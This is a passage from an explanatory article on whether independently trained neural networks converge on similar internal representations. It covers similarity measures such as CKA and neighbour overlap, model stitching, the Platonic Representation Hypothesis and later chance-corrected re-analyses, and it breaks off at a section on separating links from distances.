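# Convergence of internal representations across independently trained neural networks

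## How to tell whether two networks represent data alike

Representational convergence is the tendency of separately trained neural networks to organise the same inputs in increasingly similar ways as the networks become larger or more capable. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a stack of layers. Each layer does simple arithmetic on the numbers it receives, using adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them until the outputs are good. It usually doesn't directly constrain how the intermediate layers arrange their results, so two networks could reach the same accuracy with quite different internals. Researchers have been checking whether they do since at least 2015. Interest widened when *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that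 networks with different objectives, data and modalities (kinds of data, such as text or images) are converging on one shared statistical model of reality.

Convergence in this sense means that representations become more similar as networks increase in size or capability, so high similarity between two networks is not enough to show it. Detecting this increase requires a measure of similarity. Several exist, and they can give conflicting results for the same two networks.

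### What a representation is, and why its coordinates mislead

When a network processes a photograph, each layer produces a list of numbers, one for each of its units (also called neurons). This list, a vector, is the layer's representation of the photograph. Formally, a representation is a function that assigns a vector to every input. We can picture each input as a point in a space with one axis per unit.

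Two networks can do exactly the same thing with different internal vectors, so comparing those vectors number by number is not a reliable test of whether they represent data alike. Suppose a layer with two units puts a cat at (3, 1), a dog at (3, 2) and a truck at (−2, 0). Rotating these points a quarter turn counterclockwise about the origin moves the cat to (−1, 3), the dog to (−2, 3) and the truck to (0, −2). Every coordinate has changed, but the cat is still 1 unit from the dog and about 5.1 from the truck. If the next layer begins by multiplying the vector by a weight matrix, applying the opposite rotation to that matrix keeps the output the same. Reordering the units along with their outgoing weights also leaves the output unchanged. If one layer has 512 units and another has 1,024, their vectors can't be compared number by number at all.

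In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues measured how badly single units match in practice. They trained four copies of a network derived from AlexNet, an influential 2012 image classifier, on the ImageNet photograph collection, varying only the random starting weights. The copies classified 58.65% to 58.84% of validation images correctly. For each unit in one copy, the researchers found the unit in the same layer of another copy whose activity correlated best with its own. In the first convolutional layer (a layer that applies the same small filters at every position in the image), 17% of units had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers and fell to 75% in the fifth.

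Much of that mismatch may come from the choice of axes. When Li and colleagues instead predicted each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units, using a penalty that pushed most weights to zero, an average of 4.7 units was enough in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that the networks learn to span the same small subspaces but use different axes within them. The evidence for this is good only near the input. From the third layer on, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and the researchers did not fully know why.

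### Comparing relations among inputs

Two networks can be compared without matching their axes by looking at how each one relates the inputs to one another. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, took this idea from neuroscience, where researchers had long used it to compare brain areas, individuals and species. The method builds a table of similarities between every pair of inputs in network A, does the same for network B, and compares the two tables. With *n* inputs, both tables are *n* × *n*, however wide the layers are. The networks can receive different inputs if the inputs come in matched pairs, such as a picture and its caption.

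**Neighbour overlap** uses the least of the table. For each input *i*, list its *k* closest inputs in each network, count how many the two lists share, divide by *k*, and average over all inputs:

$$\text{overlap}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N^A_k(i)\cap N^B_k(i)|}{k}$$

Here $N^A_k(i)$ is the set of the *k* nearest neighbours of input *i* in network A. A score of 1 means that every input has the same neighbours in both networks, and 0 means that no input shares any. The nearest neighbours can be the inputs at the shortest straight-line distance or those with the largest dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Huh and colleagues use the dot product.

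**Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA)** uses the whole table. Let *X* be the matrix with one row per input and one column per unit of network A, and *Y* the same for network B, after subtracting from each column its own average. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The top line looks as if it compares units, but it equals something else: multiply A's dot product for a pair of inputs by B's dot product for the same pair, and add up the results over all pairs. The bottom line rescales the total to lie between 0 and 1. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) gives the geometric reading, in which CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables, and ranks it among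 the most widely used scores for comparing networks.

**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)**, which also comes from neuroscience, works with distances. List the distance between every pair of inputs in network A, list the distances for the same pairs in network B, and compute the correlation between the two lists:

$$\text{RSA} = \text{corr}\big(\{d_A(i,j)\}_{i<j},\ \{d_B(i,j)\}_{i<j}\big)$$

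With straight-line distance, rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly enlarging a whole representation changes none of the three scores. Stretching a single axis generally changes CKA and RSA, but neighbour overlap stays the same as long as every input keeps the same *k* neighbours. RSA is less sensitive than CKA but more sensitive than neighbour overlap. Its ordinary form also doesn't change when a constant is added to every distance, and a version that correlates the ranks of the distances instead of their sizes doesn't change as long as the distances stay in the same order.

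Researchers disagree about which differences a similarity score should ignore. One argument for ignoring all invertible linear changes, including stretching, is that the next layer's weights can undo them. An older family of scores, based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which searches for the directions in two datasets that correlate best, does ignore them. Kornblith and colleagues proved that once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, any score that ignores these changes generally gives the same value whatever the layer contains. They also observed that separately trained networks tend to share the directions in which the inputs vary most, information that such a score discards. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds that batch normalisation, a routine rescaling step, is an invertible linear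 change that alters how a network behaves.

Kornblith and colleagues compared the scores by training ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different random starts and testing how often each score matched a layer in one copy to the corresponding layer in another. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for plain linear regression and between 1.4% and 15.1% for the CCA-based scores. The gap depended on the kind of network, though, and every score they tried did reasonably well on transformers, the design behind today's language models. The test also assumes that corresponding layers are the most alike, which is plausible for copies of one design but much less so for two different designs.

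### Four inputs, two answers

A small example shows how far the scores can drift apart. Take four inputs, *p*, *q*, *r* and *s*, and two models whose representation is a single number. Model A puts the inputs at 0, 10, 21 and 33; model B puts them at 0, 1, 10 and 1000. The distances are:

| | *p–q* | *p–r* | *p–s* | *q–r* | *q–s* | *r–s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 21 | 33 | 11 | 23 | 12 |
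| Model B | 1 | 10 | 1000 | 9 | 999 | 990 |

In both models, *q* is the nearest neighbour of *p* and *r*, *p* is the nearest neighbour of *q*, and *r* is the nearest neighbour of *s*. Neighbour overlap at *k* = 1 is therefore 1.0, the highest possible score.

When each model has a single unit, linear CKA equals the squared correlation between the two lists of positions. After centring, the products of matching positions sum to 17,044, the squared positions in A sum to 606, and those in B sum to about 744,571. The score is therefore 17,044² / (606 × 744,571), or about 0.64. RSA is about 0.53 with ordinary correlation and about 0.94 with rank correlation. Even neighbour overlap drops to 0.875 when *k* is 2, because the two inputs closest to *r* are *q* and *s* in model A but *q* and *p* in model B.

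The outlier at 1000 causes the low scores. Dot products and distances both give the most weight to whatever varies most, and in model B nearly all the variation is the gap between *s* and the other inputs. Model A spreads its inputs out almost evenly. Each input has the same nearest neighbour in both models, but the distances between inputs are very different, so whether the models count as alike depends on the measure. The same problem arises with real networks. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) sort the common scores into spectral ones such as CKA, neighbourhood ones, and geometric ones such as RSA. After correcting the scores for the similarity expected by chance, they find that the evidence for convergence depends on which type is used.

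### Joining two networks

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation, whereas the scores above only describe an arrangement of points. It joins the front layers of a trained network B, up to some chosen depth, to the back layers of a trained network A from that depth on. A small new layer, usually a linear map, connects the two parts. Only this layer is trained, while the weights of A and B stay frozen. The stitching penalty is the difference between the hybrid's error on the task and A's own error.

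Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. They attached the front layers of other image classifiers to the back of AlexNet, which got 43% of test images wrong on its own. Without a learned layer at the join, the hybrids got more than 99% wrong, as expected if each network uses its own axes. With a learned layer, a front end also trained on ImageNet gave 43% errors when joined after the first convolutional layer and 50% after the fifth. A front end trained on Places, a collection of photographs of scenes, gave 43% and 65% at the same two points. The early layers were interchangeable even across datasets, but the late ones had become specific to their task.

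Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned model stitching into a general test. To check whether the joining layer was learning the task by itself, they also stitched in the front of an untrained, random network. That hybrid did badly, especially when the join came late, which suggests that a simple joining layer cannot learn the task alone. They then joined a network trained on labelled images to one that had learned its features without labels. On a small image benchmark, stitching lowered accuracy by at most 3%, while CKA between the same networks ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer.

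Stitching and CKA can diverge like this because they are sensitive to different changes. Appending 1,000 columns of random numbers to a representation lowers CKA, although a stitching layer can discard them. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way leaves CKA unchanged, since a shuffle is a kind of rotation, but an image network stitched after the shuffle should perform worse because the spatial layout is gone. A stitching penalty, such as 3% more errors, also has a plain meaning, unlike a CKA of 0.8. But the stitching result depends on the task, and every comparison requires training a new layer.

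A low penalty, however, is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined small networks at mismatched depths and reached high accuracy even when the front end stopped at a much later layer than the one it replaced. They suspect that the joining layer can find an input that works for the back end without reproducing what the back end normally receives. If so, high accuracy shows that the back end can use the front end's information, but not that the two networks represent it alike. High accuracy after joining is at least robust among networks of the same design. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) reports experiments on image networks that differed only in their random initialization, where the worst hybrid, joined after the first layer, kept 80% of the original accuracy.

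### What was known before 2024

By 2021, some results suggested that networks become more alike as they get larger. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA between separately trained image classifiers approached 1 as their layers were widened, first in the early layers. Networks trained on two related image collections had similar early layers but different late ones, and both differed greatly from untrained networks. Using stitching, Bansal and colleagues found that front layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000, and that front layers from a wider network improved a narrower one, but not the reverse. This is stronger evidence than similarity alone, because it suggests that the better network had learned a better version of the same features. The rise in CKA is less reliable evidence, since uncorrected CKA can increase with width even for unrelated representations.

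Bansal and colleagues described two extremes. In the "snowflakes" scenario, each successful network has its own incompatible internal representations. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after the novel's remark that all happy families are alike, successful networks learn roughly the same representations. Their evidence leaned towards the second, but it came entirely from image networks, mostly of the same design, and did little to show how far convergence would go.

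It remains unclear whether capable systems of every kind are converging on a single representation or share only part of the structure, such as which inputs lie near each other. It is also unclear whether systems with similar representations have similar goals and make similar decisions. Similarity scores compare how two systems arrange their inputs, and stitching tests performance on a task the experimenter picked, so neither measures what a system would choose on its own.

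## The 2024 study that proposed a shared endpoint

Work before 2024 left open how far networks would converge. Huh and three colleagues at MIT proposed that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and in different modalities "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". They named this endpoint the platonic representation, after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know real objects only by the shadows they cast on a wall. The shadows correspond to training data, and the real objects correspond to the world that produced the data.

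A "statistical model of reality" here means a representation of the joint distribution of events, or how likely they are to occur and to occur together. This distribution generates the data that networks learn from. For example, a photograph of a storm and a sentence about it record the same event. Huh and colleagues conjecture that a network that models either photographs or sentences well enough ends up representing the joint distribution behind both. This is a stronger claim than the Anna Karenina scenario, in which successful networks could be alike for any reason, such as having learned the same quirks of internet data. Experiments can show directly whether similarity rises with scale, but it is harder to observe what the networks are converging towards. Huh and colleagues derived an endpoint only for an idealised world in which every observation keeps all the information about its event.

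If the hypothesis is right, photographs should help train language models and text should help train vision models, because both lead to the same representation. A simple function should also be enough to convert one model's representation into another's. Huh and colleagues also expect larger models to make fewer false statements, provided that future training data are diverse and lose little information about the world.

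### Strong vision models resemble one another

The first of their two main experiments compared 78 vision models. Seventeen were vision transformers of many sizes, trained with several objectives. Sixty were ResNets, an older design for image networks, trained with contrastive learning, which pulls the representations of matched inputs together and pushes those of unmatched inputs apart. The last was an untrained ResNet.

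Huh and colleagues tested each of the 78 models on the 19 classification tasks of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB), which range from everyday photographs to specialised images. For each task, they trained a linear classifier on the model's frozen representation. A model counted as solving the task if it reached at least 80% of the best model's score. They grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and measured the average neighbour overlap within each group, using 1,000 images from Places-365 and *k* = 10. The models that solved the most tasks had the most similar representations, while those of the weak models differed widely from one another.

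Of the 60 contrastive ResNets, 49 have the same small design and the same objective and differ only in their training images, some realistic and some synthetic. A weak model in this set may be weak only because it learned from unhelpful images. The experiment therefore mostly compares training data, and it gives less evidence that different designs converge than one might expect from 78 models.

The link between performance and similarity also depends on the images used to measure it. Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 vision models using CKA. On datasets restricted to one kind of subject, such as flowers, models with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations, and no two accurate models had dissimilar ones. On ImageNet, which covers a wide range of subjects, the link was weak,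 and many pairs of models did well despite low similarity. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that varied photographs offer more contextual cues, so more than one strategy can succeed. This result fits poorly with the hypothesis, which would lead us to expect the closest agreement on broad data.

### Language models against vision models

The second experiment tested the bolder part of the claim, that convergence extends across modalities. Some earlier findings had suggested this, including a 2022 result, cited by Huh and colleagues, in which a single linear map was enough to feed a vision model's representations into a language model, which could then caption images and answer questions about them. They added a test of whether the similarity between vision and language models grows as the models improve.

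Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. They ran each image through a vision model and each caption through a language model, then computed the neighbour overlap between the two with *k* = 10. The language models came from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA). Each language model's quality score was 1 minus the number of bits per byte it needed to encode a sample of web text, so better prediction gave a higher score. Similarity to the vision models rose roughly linearly with this score. Better vision models were also more similar to the language models. CLIP, a vision model trained on images paired with text, was the most similar, and its similarity fell after further training on image classification.

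The highest score was only about 0.16, meaning that on average fewer than two of an input's ten neighbours match. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated models would share about 1% of their neighbours by chance, so 0.16 is well above that simple baseline. But Huh and colleagues reported the best score over all pairs of layers, which raises the score that unrelated models can reach. Gröger and colleagues later re-scored such comparisons against chance.

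The trend also depended on the similarity measure. When Huh and colleagues first tried CKA, they found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. They preferred neighbour overlap because CKA also counts how similarly a model represents unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, and they doubted that this was important. When they restricted CKA to near neighbours, the trend became clearer as they shrank the neighbourhood. Their original evidence therefore concerned local structure, while their hypothesis concerns whole representations. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) treats this gap as a main reason why later re-analyses disagree.

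If networks are converging on an accurate model of the world, language models that are more similar to a vision model should perform better on other tasks. Huh and colleagues checked this on two benchmarks. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, scores rose linearly with similarity to DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they describe a pattern closer to "emergence", in which an ability appears rather suddenly beyond some level. Neither result shows that similarity causes better scores, since larger language models tend to do better on everything.

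Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, repeated both kinds of test with 21 language models, including newer ones from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek families. They compared each model's neighbour overlap with DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, against its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. The correlation was 0.46 on the original Wikipedia images and 0.66 on DOCCI, a collection with long, detailed human-written captions. On a third collection, with short machine-written captions, it was 0.26, too weak to distinguish from no trend. Similarity on DOCCI also correlated with scores on ARC, a set of science questions (0.73), but not significantly with GSM8K scores. Herbst and colleagues think this is because mathematical reasoning depends less on the factual knowledge that images and text share. The trend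 therefore also appears in newer models, but it is stronger for world knowledge than for general ability.

### The colour study

Huh and colleagues ran a smaller study of what the shared structure might be. It built on 2021 work by Abdou and colleagues, who had found that language models arrange colour words much as people perceive the colours.

For vision, the study estimated how often each pair of colours appears within four pixels of each other in small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, without using a neural network. From these counts it computed the pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of the ratio between how often two colours occur together and how often they would if they occurred independently. Colours with higher values counted as closer. For language, the study put 20 colour words into short sentences and measured the distances between the words' representations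 in each of two language models. One model had learned by predicting hidden words, and the other had further contrastive training.

They then laid out each set of colours in three dimensions so that the distances between points matched the measured ones as closely as possible. Once they had rotated, flipped and rescaled the layouts, all three looked roughly like CIELAB, a standard colour space designed so that equal distances correspond to equal perceived differences.

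The result illustrates the proposed mechanism well, since it shows that patterns of co-occurrence in pixels and in text can recover the same structure. It is also an easy case, because colour needs only three dimensions, and the study used about 20 colour words and compared the plots by eye. Most of what photographs and sentences record has no agreed map like CIELAB to check against.

### More tasks, fewer solutions

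Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence, which they call the multitask scaling, capacity and simplicity bias hypotheses. They did not test any of them separately. Their experiments compare already trained models in which size, data and training method vary together, so a rise in similarity is consistent with all three.

According to the multitask scaling hypothesis, every training example and every task rules out some representations, so fewer representations are good enough for a network trained on more tasks. For example, a network that only has to name the shape in pictures of coloured shapes can keep or discard the colour, but it has to keep the colour if it must name that too. Huh and colleagues add that, with enough data, a network that fits its dataset comes close to fitting the process that generated the data, so the remaining representations should capture the structure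 of the world. They predict that networks which learn many tasks will be alike even if they learn different ones, as long as the tasks concern the same world. Having fewer possible representations doesn't guarantee this, however, because those that remain could still be very different from each other.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, separated the effect of shared tasks from that of shared data. To vary the data, they trained pairs of small networks on datasets that shared anywhere from none to all of their examples. CKA rose with the overlap in nearly every case. To vary the task, they built images that each combined a shape, a digit and a colour, gave both networks the same images, and varied the labels. At the lowest level of overlap, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. At the middle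 level, each learned two attributes, one of which they shared. At the highest, both learned all three. CKA again rose with the overlap, including on images from other collections.

Li, Vu and colleagues summarised the strength of each effect as the mutual information between the amount of overlap and CKA, meaning how much knowing one tells you about the other. It was 0.360 for shared data, 0.566 for shared tasks, and 0.747 when both increased together. The ranking is tentative, because the figure for shared tasks comes from one artificial image collection and one network design, while the other two average over several kinds of network. On two image collections, raising task and data overlap together lowered CKA when it was measured on the kind of images the networks had trained on. In the labelling experiment, each network also learns more attributes as the tasks overlap more, so the result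 cannot show whether networks become alike because they have more tasks or because they have the same ones.

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested that distinction directly. He trained small transformers on geometric questions about the locations of 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two cities or whether two line segments cross. The networks received code numbers for the cities and the answers, but never the coordinates. Networks trained on a single task reached high accuracy but arranged the cities differently in their internal representations, even when they were trained on the same task from different random starts. Park then trained networks on two or three tasks each and compared only those with no task in common. Average CKA rose to about 0.85 in the later layers he examined.

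This is the best controlled evidence for the multitask scaling hypothesis, because the networks became more alike without sharing any tasks. Park calls it partial, since he used one network design and one modality. His tasks were also all calculations on the same pair of coordinates, which gave the networks a simple common structure to find. Real tasks, such as translating poetry and diagnosing a rash, may have much less in common. Learning a shared map also did not guarantee that a network would extend it to new data. When Park added 100 invented cities to a network that had learned all seven tasks, further training that included the distance task often failed to place them on the existing map.

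### Larger models and simpler solutions

The capacity hypothesis assumes that there is one best representation for the usual training objectives. A small network may be unable to express it, so two small networks learn different approximations. Larger networks can express more functions, so with enough data and good optimisation they should end up close to the best representation and to each other, even if their designs differ. Similarity should therefore rise with size when data and objective stay fixed. This prediction depends mostly on the assumption of a single optimum. If several representations are equally good, extra size does not make networks more likely to learn the same one.

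Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA rises as copies of one image classifier get wider, which fits this prediction but covers only one network design. Evidence from more varied models is less favourable. Ciernik and colleagues sorted their 64 vision models by objective, design, training data and size. Models trained on images paired with text were the most alike, whatever their design or data, while there were no clear groups by size. Pairs of models that were relatively similar on one image collection largely remained so on others, with an average correlation of 0.756 between collections. The training objective affected this consistency most and size affected it less, with models trained without labels the most consistent. These models were already trained rather than built for a controlled experiment, and the objective was confounded with the data because only models trained on image-text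 pairs had used the largest datasets. Still, the study gives little sign that size alone makes models more alike when their objectives differ.

The simplicity bias hypothesis addresses a problem with the capacity hypothesis. A larger network can also fit the same data in more ways, including needlessly complicated ones, so size alone might make networks less alike. Huh and colleagues argue that deep networks favour simple fits, partly because developers penalise large weights and partly because the networks tend towards simple fits even without that penalty. They also claim that this bias strengthens with size. If so, large networks should settle on the same simple solutions.

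Two later studies complicate this, although neither measures similarity between networks. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) build on evidence that the bias comes from ReLU, a common activation function (the nonlinear step applied to each unit's output). They let networks learn their own activation functions instead. On image tasks, the best learned functions were nearly identical to the standard ones, but on tables of data and several other problems, functions that favoured more complex solutions performed better. The bias may therefore come partly from design choices that developers share, and it may not suit every problem.

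*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, in which a network learns a more complex rule only if the rule shortens the description of the data enough to offset its added complexity. The theory predicts that networks use simple shortcuts when data are scarce and switch to more complex features as data grow, and the paper's experiments on partly artificial data followed this pattern. Two networks with the same bias toward simplicity could therefore learn different features if one had much more data. This is compatible with convergence at very large scale, but it means that which solution counts as simplest depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the network.

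### Limits that Huh and colleagues acknowledged

Huh and colleagues list several reasons why convergence might be incomplete. Their tests covered only vision and language, and they say other fields do not yet show the same level of convergence. Robotics, for example, has no standard way to represent the state of the world, and slow, expensive hardware limits how much varied data researchers can collect. Their argument also applies only to systems trained to do well on many tasks. A program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may share very little, and for a narrow purpose, a shortcut unrelated to the wider world could work better than an accurate model of it.

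They also warn that convergence may partly reflect the people who build the models. Developers often aim for human-like performance, and designs that suit the available chips tend to succeed, so models could become alike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Some later results support this concern. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, reports that untrained models had more similar representations than trained ones, which shows that a shared design can produce high similarity scores without training. It concludes that the similarity left after training comes from shared design and data statistics, but the untrained models alone do not prove this, because training could replace one source of similarity with another. In a small comparison, *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language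 Models* (2026) found that three language models of the same general design had higher CKA with each other than with a model of a different design, although neighbour overlap did not separate the two groups.

The most basic objection is that modalities carry different information. A sentence cannot convey everything about watching a total solar eclipse, and a belief in freedom of speech is hard to express in a picture. Huh and colleagues concede that two models can't reach the same representation if their inputs contain fundamentally different information. They suggest a weaker hypothesis, in which similarity rises only up to a cap set by how much information the inputs share and by the capacity of each model. As a first test, they took images with very detailed captions and had a language model shorten the captions to various lengths. The average neighbour overlap between language and vision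 models was higher for longer captions.

Later experiments confirm that the inputs matter a great deal. In *Dynamic Reflections*, Zhu, Han and colleagues (2025) used short videos, each with ten captions by different people. With one frame and one caption, the best image model reached about 0.18 with the older language models and about 0.21 with a newer one. With more frames and captions, the best scores approached 0.4 without any retraining. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) found that averaging a language model's representations of several captions for an image made it easier to predict one model's representations from the other's, though the gains levelled off at about ten captions. Because the captions beyond the fifth were machine paraphrases, part of the gain may come from averaging out quirks of wording rather than from extra information about the image.

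Huh and colleagues left open whether a top score of 0.16 out of 1 means strong agreement plus noise or weak agreement with major differences unexplained. Herbst and colleagues' results allow a comparison with the scores of two models of the same modality, which is a better yardstick than the theoretical maximum. On the Wikipedia images, two vision models reached at most 0.54 and two language models about 0.5, while the best of the vision-language pairs they mapped layer by layer reached 0.14. On images with cleaner human-written captions, separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3, which is higher than CLIP, a model trained on matched images and text, but still well below what two models of the same modality reach. Shortening the detailed captions to a tenth of their length lowered the scores but reduced their correlation with MMLU accuracy only from 0.66 to 0.59. Poor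 captions therefore explain part of the low score, but a substantial gap between vision and language remains when the captions are good.

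## Re-scoring the same models against chance

The best neighbour overlap between a vision model and a language model in the 2024 study was about 0.16. To judge that score, we need to know what two unrelated models would get. Gröger and colleagues calculated this chance level for the common similarity scores and found that it rises with model size for several of them, including CKA. Some of the apparent convergence could therefore come from the scores themselves. In an ICML 2026 paper, they re-scored the models from the 2024 study and proposed a narrower hypothesis. Two later papers from the same year dispute parts of their interpretation.

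### Why unrelated models score above zero

The top line of CKA adds up the squared covariances between every unit of one network and every unit of the other. If the networks are unrelated, all the true covariances are zero. But a covariance estimated from *n* inputs is almost never exactly zero, and squaring makes every error positive, so the errors add up instead of cancelling. When each unit has a variance of 1, the average squared error is 1/(*n* − 1). For layers with $d_A$ and $d_B$ units, the expected total is

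$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \tilde{C}\rVert_F^2\big] = \frac{d_A\, d_B}{n-1}$$

where $\tilde{C}$ is the table of estimated covariances. The bottom line of CKA also grows with width, but not fast enough to cancel this. The chance level that remains is roughly proportional to *d*/*n*, the number of units divided by the number of inputs.

If both layers have *d* units and every unit is independent random noise, the chance level is about *d*/(*n* + *d*), where *n* is the number of inputs. With the 1,024 inputs of the 2024 study, that is 0.2 for layers of 256 units, 0.5 for 1,024 and 0.8 for 4,096. Real layers have lower chance levels because their units are correlated, but wide models still tend to look more alike than narrow ones even if they have learned nothing in common.

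Width also inflates the score of models that really are similar. Gröger and colleagues simulated two networks that share part of their signal and proved that, with a fixed number of inputs, CKA approaches 1 as the layers widen, however little the networks share. This happens because random vectors in a space with very many dimensions are nearly all at right angles to each other. Each network's table of similarities then shows every input as similar only to itself, so the two tables match almost perfectly.

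The chance level of neighbour overlap does not depend on model width, because the score depends only on which inputs are closest. If two models are unrelated, their sets of *k* nearest neighbours for an input are independent picks from the *n* − 1 other inputs. The sets share *k*²/(*n* − 1) neighbours on average, so the expected overlap is *k*/(*n* − 1), which gives the 1% baseline for the 2024 study. The researcher chooses *k*, whereas the width comes with the model. RSA's chance level stayed near zero at every width in Gröger and colleagues' simulations, although their before-and-after comparison of trends in real models does not include RSA.

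Depth adds a second kind of inflation. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a vision model corresponds to which layer of a language model, so researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 give 768 pairs. Even if all 768 scores are due to chance, the highest will be above average, and the expected excess can grow with the number of pairs. When Gröger and colleagues compared simulated models made of random numbers, the highest CKA rose steadily as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128. Larger models are usually wider and deeper, so the two effects compound.

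### How the correction works

Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level directly instead of deriving a formula for each score. For a vision model and a language model, the procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the similarity score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions so that images and captions no longer match, and find the highest score over all pairs of layers again. Use the same shuffle in every layer, and repeat the step with 500 different shuffles.
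3. Sort the real score and the 500 shuffled scores from lowest to highest, and take the 476th of these 501 values as the threshold. Unrelated models would exceed it no more than 5% of the time.
4. Rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

$$\text{calibrated score} = \max\left(\frac{\text{observed} - \text{threshold}}{1 - \text{threshold}},\ 0\right)$$

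For example, a CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20. A neighbour overlap of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 becomes about 0.14, so it barely changes.

Shuffling breaks the match between the two models but leaves each model's own representation unchanged, including its width and the spread of its inputs, so any similarity that remains must come from chance. Recomputing the maximum in step 2 is essential. When Gröger and colleagues instead corrected each pair of layers separately and then took the highest corrected score, deeper models still scored higher in simulations with no real similarity.

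The method passed several checks. On unrelated random data, it found similarity at most 5% of the time, as intended. For CKA, it gave nearly the same values as debiased CKA, an existing correction that uses a formula to remove the chance level. On pairs of real vision models that differed only in width, the threshold rose with the combined width of the two layers (a correlation of 0.88). The shuffle assumes that all inputs are interchangeable, which can be false in practice. If a dataset contains groups, such as several photographs of the same building, the researcher has to shuffle in a way that keeps the groups intact.

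### What survived the correction

Gröger and colleagues repeated the 2024 comparison on the same 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images, using 12 language models and 17 vision models (204 pairs). For each score, they computed the correlation between a language model's capability rank and its similarity to the vision models, before and after calibration.

| Score | Correlation before | Correlation after |
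|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Procrustes distance is the mismatch left after rotating one representation to fit the other as closely as possible. Gröger and colleagues converted this distance to a similarity. Because it is slow to calibrate, they computed it only on the 48 pairs that involve the DINOv2 vision models. The other rows cover all 204 pairs.

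The scores that use every distance lost much of their trend, while neighbour overlap kept nearly all of it. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the width and depth of the models produced most of the apparent global convergence. But a correlation of 0.45 is still a trend, though a weaker one. All 204 pairs scored above chance on both CKA and neighbour overlap, so vision and language models do share some global structure. The calibration casts doubt on whether they share more of it as they become more capable. The correlations measure how consistently a score rises, not how far.

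Gröger and colleagues found a similar result for video when they compared the same families of language models with the VideoMAE family of video models on 1,024 captioned videos. Calibrated CKA showed no trend with language model capability. Neighbour overlap rose with capability only for the two largest video models, which suggests that a weak video model limits the similarity no matter how good the language model is.

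They also tested whether models agree on how close the nearest inputs are, as well as on which inputs are nearest, using a version of CKA that gives weight only to inputs within a chosen radius. At the smallest radius, most pairs scored no better than chance. The test is weak, because at that radius nearly every input counts as similar only to itself. Uncalibrated scores were close to 1, as they would be for almost any two wide models, so the test had little room to detect agreement.

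On this evidence, Gröger and colleagues proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks trained with different objectives, data and modalities "are converging to shared *local neighborhood relationships*". They named it after Aristotle, Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things in his *Categories*. The claim is weaker than the Platonic one, because two models that agree on all distances must also agree on which inputs are neighbours, but models can agree on neighbours without agreeing on distances. In the earlier example with four inputs, both models had the same nearest neighbours, although one placed an input almost a thousand units from the rest. Gröger and colleagues therefore describe their hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic one, and leave open why networks would agree on neighbours but not on distances.

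### Separating links from distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap is local and uses only which inputs are linked, while CKA covers the whole arrangement and also depends on how far apart the inputs are. If one score keeps its trend and the other loses it, either difference could be the cause. Finding out which requires a score that covers the whole arrangement but ignores distances.

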